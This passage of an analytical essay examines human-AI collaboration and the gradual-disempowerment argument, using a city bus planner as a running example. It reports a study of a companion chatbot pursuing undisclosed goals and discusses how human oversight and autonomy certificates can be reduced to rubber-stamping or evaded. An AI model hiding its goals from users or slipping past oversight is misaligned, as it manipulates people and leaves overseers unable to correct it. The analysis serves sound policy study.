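|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone | It totals the ticket records overnight |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform best | It drafts the timetable after she confirms the school holidays |
| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and outperform either alone | They forecast demand together, and she supplies what the ticket data leave out |
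| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | It can't rank the routes until she decides how to weigh patients against students |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | She runs a hostile public meeting while it looks up figures |

A higher level isn't meant to be better. The planner probably gains nothing from being an equal partner in adding up tickets.

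Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on computers. They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and two websites for online work, so the sample may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology. For comparison, 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement the tasks required with the technology of the time.

Workers chose H3 most often in 47 of the 104 occupations. They wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5 per cent of tasks, agreed with the experts on 26.9 per cent, and wanted less involvement on the remaining quarter or so.

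For 46.1 per cent of tasks, workers were on average in favour of an AI doing the whole task for them, even after the survey had asked them to think about losing their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, they favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks, and several said they wanted help with the tedious parts of their workflow but not with the creative work.

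These results are good evidence that many workers expect to stay involved, but weak evidence that they want to be equal partners with AI, which is how Shao and colleagues interpret H3. Respondents rated how much collaboration a worker and an AI would need to complete a task effectively, and the middle answer, H3, was labelled "moderate collaboration needed". Someone can think a task needs moderate collaboration and still want to be in charge. People who are unsure also tend to choose the middle of a five-point scale.

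The experts' ratings have gone out of date faster than the workers' preferences. In early 2025, the experts thought that only two of the 104 occupations, mathematics and aerospace engineering, mostly needed continuous human involvement. The following year, agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with very little mathematical input from a person. Experts rating the same tasks now would probably find human input necessary for many fewer of them. Unless workers' preferences have changed as much, the gap between the human involvement they want and the amount the technology requires has grown.

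Employers will then have to decide whether a worker's wish to stay involved is reason enough to involve her. Both groups associated the tasks that most needed people with interpersonal communication, which suggests that the planner might gladly give up the spreadsheets if she could spend the time with residents. Her director might instead fill that time by giving her a second city to plan.

### When the relationship is the product

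The planner values a demand forecast because she needs a bus route, but the user of an AI companion may want only the conversation. The relationship itself is the product, and the company that makes the companion usually benefits when the user returns.

In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had one. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent of those in Poland.

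Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say their data can't show whether lonely people turn to AI, AI companionship affects people's social lives, or something else explains the link. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town may feel lonely and also have more time to talk to a chatbot. One participant in the research for *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", which suggests that in this case the loneliness came first. But the same research found that some users came to depend on a companion for advice after it had repeatedly supported them, so the influence could run in both directions.

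Experiments can separate these explanations if researchers control how each person uses the AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

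On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because everyone in the study used one. The season or a holiday could have had the same effects.

The most widely cited result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user about 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start but did not assign how much time each person spent, so this result is a correlation even though it comes from a randomised experiment. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and also become lonelier.

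The effects of voice and topic are better evidence of cause, but they were small and somewhat surprising, since one might expect a humanlike voice and intimate conversation to increase dependence. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

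Even these comparisons are not fully random. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed. Fang and colleagues compared the groups as if they had used the chatbot for the same time, but the voice may have caused the extra use. If longer use makes people lonelier, this method would hide part of the harm. The apparent advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared among heavier users.

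*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships with others. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. These results are evidence against the idea that companions quickly harm most users, but three weeks of assigned chats may have little in common with a relationship that someone chooses and keeps up for a year. The trial was also too small to rule out modest effects or to provide much evidence about rare cases of severe dependence.

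### Two weeks without an assistant

Ordinary assistants could also affect people's social lives by answering questions people would otherwise have asked each other. When the planner wants to know why drivers avoid Mill Street, she can ask the AI or walk down to the depot and ask the drivers. The AI is quicker, but at the depot she might also hear about the drivers' new rota and stay for a coffee.

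In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 people to stop for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked more than 30 services. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

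| Outcome of 14 days without AI, compared with one day | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| In-person interactions, during the two weeks | +0.18 |
| Social support, during the two weeks | +0.10 |
| Loneliness, two weeks later | −0.16 |
| Sense of competence, two weeks later | +0.18 |
| Sense of autonomy, two weeks later | +0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant but small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 means the average person in the 14-day group was less lonely than about 54 per cent of the one-day group. Giving up AI did not detectably change people's mood or wider well-being. It also did not change how long they worked, but the study does not report how much they got done.

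People's explanations fit the idea that AI replaces some everyday contact. In 7.7 per cent of comments from the 14-day group, people said they had turned to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 18.8 per cent, they described seeking more interaction in general, but in 42.3 per cent they reported little or no change. People who had used ChatGPT for longer became less lonely than newer users did, but how long they used it each day made no difference.

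This is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use can affect people's social lives, because the people who stopped for longer were chosen at random. It doesn't prove that AI had made them lonelier, since someone who agrees to give up a tool for two weeks may make a special effort to see friends. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied for 14 days earned an $80 bonus, compared with under $6 for the others. Everyone had said beforehand that they would accept $40 a week to stop, so people who felt unable to work without AI probably didn't take part.

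Only 74 per cent of the one-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86 per cent of the 14-day group. If the less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, the effect would look bigger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments can't account for differences that the researchers didn't measure.

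The results for competence and autonomy need the most caution. They appeared only in a follow-up two weeks after the experiment, to which about 70 per cent of the original participants responded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take time to develop. Perhaps people gained confidence by finding that they could manage without AI. If so, the planner might benefit from an occasional week without it.

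### Would people do best as an AI's equal?

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes high-quality collaboration with AI as a genuine partnership rather than the use of a passive tool. It cites studies in which employees found work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. One could conclude that people flourish most as equal partners of AI.

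But besides having an AI teammate, the employees had a say and kept responsibility, and either of these could make work more meaningful even if everyone regarded the AI as a tool. Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment helps to separate these explanations. Students who worked jointly with the AI throughout did better than those who only approved its output, as the partnership ideal would predict. But students who came up with the ideas alone and then gave the writing to the AI did about as well, and the two groups did not differ detectably in pride or even in their sense of partnership. The benefit seems to have come from having a real share in the creative choices, whether or not the work was equal.

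Equal partnership with AI in everything could also deprive people of something they value, because some want to hand work over and others want to keep control. Workers wanted to hand over nearly half of their tasks completely, and some participants in the Human Tool experiment found that stories took less effort when the AI was in charge. An editor, by contrast, may want the final say on every sentence.

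Companions come closest to being social equals, but someone else has usually chosen their goals. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, without telling them that it had a goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings. When the researchers later revealed Day's strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. The study is small, but it shows that a relationship with a companion can feel mutual even when the companion is following instructions the user has never seen.

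None of these studies directly tests whether equal partnership is best, because none compares it with other arrangements over months and measures people's competence, judgement and friendships as well as their satisfaction. A city with several planning offices could run such a test by randomly assigning some planners an AI that shares every task equally, letting the others choose which tasks to keep, and comparing the two groups a year later. The researchers would also have to ask the planners' colleagues, since a planner who is happy with her AI may not have noticed that she no longer visits the depot.

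## From single partnerships to society: competition and the loss of human influence

A planner can work well with an AI, enjoy her job and improve her city's bus service. But if planning offices everywhere work this way, city governments will need planners less, and in time they may also need less from their residents, even though no single office would have chosen that outcome.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

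Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this worry. Many accounts of AI risk describe a system that suddenly seizes power. Theirs needs no such event, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people could lose control this way even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
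2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI can replace much of that work and thought, which weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. For example, a company that grows rich can use its money to influence laws and public opinion.
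6. If they all drift in the same direction, people could permanently lose the power to shape their future, and perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

Much of the argument depends on the influence people have because others need them. Suppose a mayor wants a bus line that mainly serves a friend's shopping centre. He needs a planner to design it, drivers to run it and residents whose wages he can tax. The planner can refuse, the drivers can strike and the residents can move away. If agents design the line, software drives the buses and the city gets most of its revenue by taxing data centres, he needs none of them. The residents can still vote him out, but he has less reason to worry about them between elections. Developers could train agents to refuse improper orders, but then the developers would decide which orders are improper.

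Governments that depend on oil revenue are a rough parallel, since many tax their people lightly and take little notice of them. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was a democracy long before it found oil. Institutions that people build while others still need them may therefore outlast the need. Pensioners are another reason for doubt, because they do little paid work but have a lot of political influence. However, they live in societies that depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if employers needed hardly anyone.

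People might not notice the loss at first. They could grow richer for years as AI makes goods cheaper, while their share of income and influence shrinks.

### Competing with human-AI teams

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about AI that replaces people. *Who's in Charge?* adds an earlier stage, in which people working without AI compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams' work is cheaper or better in other ways, it could win even if it expresses human values less well.

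Suppose one planner writes her reports alone, while a rival using an AI writes five in the time she takes to write one. The AI gives more weight to short journey times than to access for people who walk slowly, and the rival is too busy to question its criteria. If cities buy the cheaper AI-assisted reports, bus routes across the country will come to put speed ahead of access, although no planner or city chose this.

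Small effects can also compound. According to *Who's in Charge?*, people who repeatedly act on distorted beliefs or inauthentic values may end up in situations that reflect those distortions. Something similar could happen to a city. A fast bus line with few stops attracts passengers who can walk to it, so the next year's ticket data seem to show that few slow walkers want a bus.

There is little direct evidence for this stage. The study found the most potential for disempowerment in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and very little in software development, where companies compete much harder. But it could have missed cases like the rival's, because a planner who accepts an AI's default criteria leaves no sign in the transcript that she has given up a value. Experiments have found that people who write with AI produce more similar texts. This suggests that the AI influences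 the content, but it isn't evidence that the AI changes the values behind it. A better test would be to give the same route decision to planners with and without AI, compare the priorities in their recommendations, and later ask each planner which priorities she endorses.

### Does competition push people out?

Suppose two consultancies sell route plans to ten cities. A plan costs £30,000 to produce with a human planner and £10,000 with AI agents alone, and the cities think both kinds are equally good. If both firms employ planners and charge £40,000, each sells five plans and makes £50,000. One firm then drops its planners, charges £35,000, wins all ten cities and makes £250,000. The other has to drop its planners too. If competition then pushes the price down to £15,000, each firm sells five plans and makes £25,000, half of what it made at the start. Neither firm can bring its planners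 back unless the other does too, because its plans would cost twice the market price to produce.

The cities save £25,000 per plan, but the planners have gone without anyone deciding that cities would be better off without them. The example also assumes that agents alone do the job as well as planners with agents. The experiments on synergy make that plausible for some tasks, since a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

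Mathematics provides a clear case of AI working without people. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the number of steps needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this assumption. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and the researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. According to the paper's label, humans understand "some parts" of it.

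In another case, Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner, who left the mathematical choices to Claude, told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. They found a new lower bound related to the problem.

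These cases show that a person can add very little to the intellectual work, even at the frontier of a field. They are weaker evidence about planning offices, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a route is fair. An employer who removes the planner also loses someone who might have noticed that the forecast left out passengers who pay cash.

Faster AI also increases the pressure to remove people from the work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Suppose a bus project takes 30 hours of agent work and three hours of the planner's time. Removing her would shorten it by 9 per cent. If the agents become ten times faster, the project takes six hours, and removing her would cut that in half, even though she works as fast as before.

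AI companies already face a version of this problem. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, described it in a November 2026 letter to the prime minister. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports from the letter that the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. If checking an hour of agent work takes six minutes, checking all of it would have taken 24 minutes a day in January and would take nearly five hours now. At Anthropic, AI leads 26 per cent of research and development, with people only supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February.

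So far, these figures show researchers moving from doing the work to supervising it, but not that companies have stopped needing them. Public offices also face weaker competition than companies, since no rival city can take over the planner's passengers. She is more likely to lose her job when the council needs to cut its budget and learns that a neighbouring city has managed without a planner.

### Reasons to keep a person

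Employers have reasons to keep people even when AI does most of the work better, but some of those reasons weaken more than others as AI improves.

| Reason to keep the planner | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|
| She knows things the AI doesn't | Weakens, though some local facts stay hard to collect |
| Someone must answer for mistakes | Weakens if insurers find that the AI alone makes fewer of them |
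| The law requires a person | Doesn't weaken by itself, but the pressure to change or evade the law grows |
| Residents want to deal with a person | Uncertain, but keeping her becomes relatively more expensive |
| Someone must decide what the bus is for | Remains, but may take very few people |

Domain knowledge is valuable today. In Anthropic's coding data, people with a working knowledge of the task succeeded about twice as often as novices. Sumner's case suggests that this advantage can disappear once a model has enough of that knowledge. The planner may still know why drivers avoid Mill Street, but she can give an agent that fact without having any say over the route.

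Feng and colleagues note that in high-stakes work, leaving the user out can create accountability problems and have legal consequences. Liability gives an employer a reason to keep someone whom a court or the public can hold responsible, even if that person has little control. A council could keep the planner to sign the agent's reports and blame her when one is wrong. This would satisfy the council's lawyers but give residents no more influence.

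Customers' wishes are harder to predict. Residents at an angry public meeting may insist on a human, and some people may value human contact more as it becomes rarer. But many who say they want a human planner might not pay higher fares for one.

The need for people to set goals lasts longest, because better forecasts can't settle how much a patient's journey should count relative to a student's. But setting a goal can take one sentence, as it did for Sumner, and one official could write the priorities for a hundred cities in an afternoon. People would still decide what buses are for, but very few would take part in the decision. If AI will always need human goals, that is a much stronger reason to expect a few people to keep their influence than to expect everyone else to.

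### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop this process even if they notice it, because pressure in one part of society weakens the others. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Checks and balances help most when only one institution goes wrong, and they may fail if AI reduces the need for people in all institutions at once.

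Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects in more detail that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. The scenario describes a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas past technologies have provoked conflict, and people have organised to change how those technologies developed. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

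Jedlička also argues that people react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly think it is about to. Similarly, planners who expect agents to replace them might strike years before any agent could do their job. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break of this kind, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. He thinks the worst disruption may come from such reactions.

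Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out important forces, which is a good reason to doubt that events will follow the six steps exactly. But his objection doesn't show that opposition would succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues' central argument is that this need will shrink. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will organise while they still have the power to bargain. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out before Jedlička's paper, so it answers only simpler versions of his objection.

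Even well-designed AI that faithfully helps its users protect their interests may not solve the problem, because it can reduce other people's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates an assistant helping one party in a simple grid world while a bystander shares the space. Once the assistant could intervene directly, the bystander lost influence over its surroundings in 96 per cent of the generated settings if the assistant inferred and pursued its user's goal, and in 27 per cent if it tried to expand the user's own options. The difference suggests that the aim developers give an assistant greatly affects how often bystanders lose influence. A grid world can't show how often this happens in cities, but the planner's agent could likewise serve her perfectly while leaving residents with less say.

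### Autonomy certificates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They warn that companies will have a reason to evade mandatory oversight if it makes them less competitive.

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would make evasion easier to detect. To get one, a developer would submit an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never operates above a stated level of autonomy. The outside body that tests the agent could be a government agency such as the AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

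If every consultancy had to use agents that ask a user about important choices, neither firm in the earlier example could win contracts by dropping its planners completely. A voluntary certificate would have much less effect, since the firm without one could still charge less. A national rule would have the same weakness if cities could buy plans abroad.

Certificates would also leave two large gaps. Feng and colleagues define a user as any person or AI that makes the initial request, so an agent could consult another AI at every step and still meet the terms of its certificate. And because each certificate covers a single agent, it wouldn't limit how many agents one person supervises. A planner with 50 agents that each ask four questions a day would have 200 questions to answer, or about two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day. All 50 agents could meet the terms of their certificates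 even if she clicked through their questions with little thought.

### Official calls for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations must agree on a core principle: people must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that Britain wants in an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

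- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is close to Anthropic's goal that people be able to monitor agents and intervene, and it will be hard to meet. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's letter as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The statement also doesn't specify who "we" are. A developer might be able to stop the planner's agent when the planner can't, and the planner might be able to stop it when the residents can't.

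Some AI companies also want limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, to keep humans in the loop, according to a letter to a parliamentary committee from the company's head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026). Under a speed limit, companies would gain less by removing the people who slow them down, but it would work only if it also bound their competitors.

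The same correspondence shows why outsiders may struggle to enforce such a limit. Anthropic let METR examine internal data on how much AI speeds up its research. METR estimated that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic then declined to give the committee the full report because some details could help other developers. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy.

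Both sides of the dispute over gradual disempowerment can find support here. As Jedlička would expect, a prime minister, a parliamentary committee and a company's own chief executive are pushing back. But competition has already limited what one of them can find out, which is what Kulveit and colleagues would expect.

### What a rule on human control must specify

A rule that only requires a person to be present could leave almost everything to the AI. Most of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous command, and a law that counted approvals would have treated each one as human control. A useful rule would have to be more specific.

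| Question | Rule that requires only presence | Rule that could give control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control? | The agent's user, which may be another AI | A named person who answers to the council |
| What does she decide? | Whether to approve the recommended route | How to compare routes, before the agent compares them |
| What does she see? | The recommendation | The rejected routes and known gaps in the data, in plain language |
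| How much must she supervise? | No limit | A maximum number of agents and decisions per day |
| What can she do? | Approve or refuse | Also change the criteria, pause the agent or withdraw its access |
| How do inspectors check? | They count approvals | They plant mistakes and count how many she catches |

Inspectors would need to plant a fair number of mistakes. If they planted only ten and required a supervisor to catch at least eight, someone who catches 70 per cent of mistakes on average would still pass about 38 per cent of the time. Inspectors would also have to include safe decisions, or a supervisor could pass by refusing everything.

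The rule would have to protect supervisors who use their power. If the director counts each pause as a delay and mentions it at the planner's yearly review, the planner will soon stop pausing the agent. Residents also need some way to object, because the planner could have complete control of the agent and still ignore them. The council could publish the criteria for choosing a route and let people challenge them before the agent starts work.

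A right to stop the agent is of little use if the city can't manage without it. If the planner has retired, the trainee never learned to estimate demand, and every timetable depends on the agent, the council will hesitate to switch the agent off even when it sees that something is wrong. A rule could require offices to plan without the agent for a few days each year, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to spend part of each shift on manual control. A consultancy that skipped those days would save money, so the rule would have to apply to all competing consultancies.
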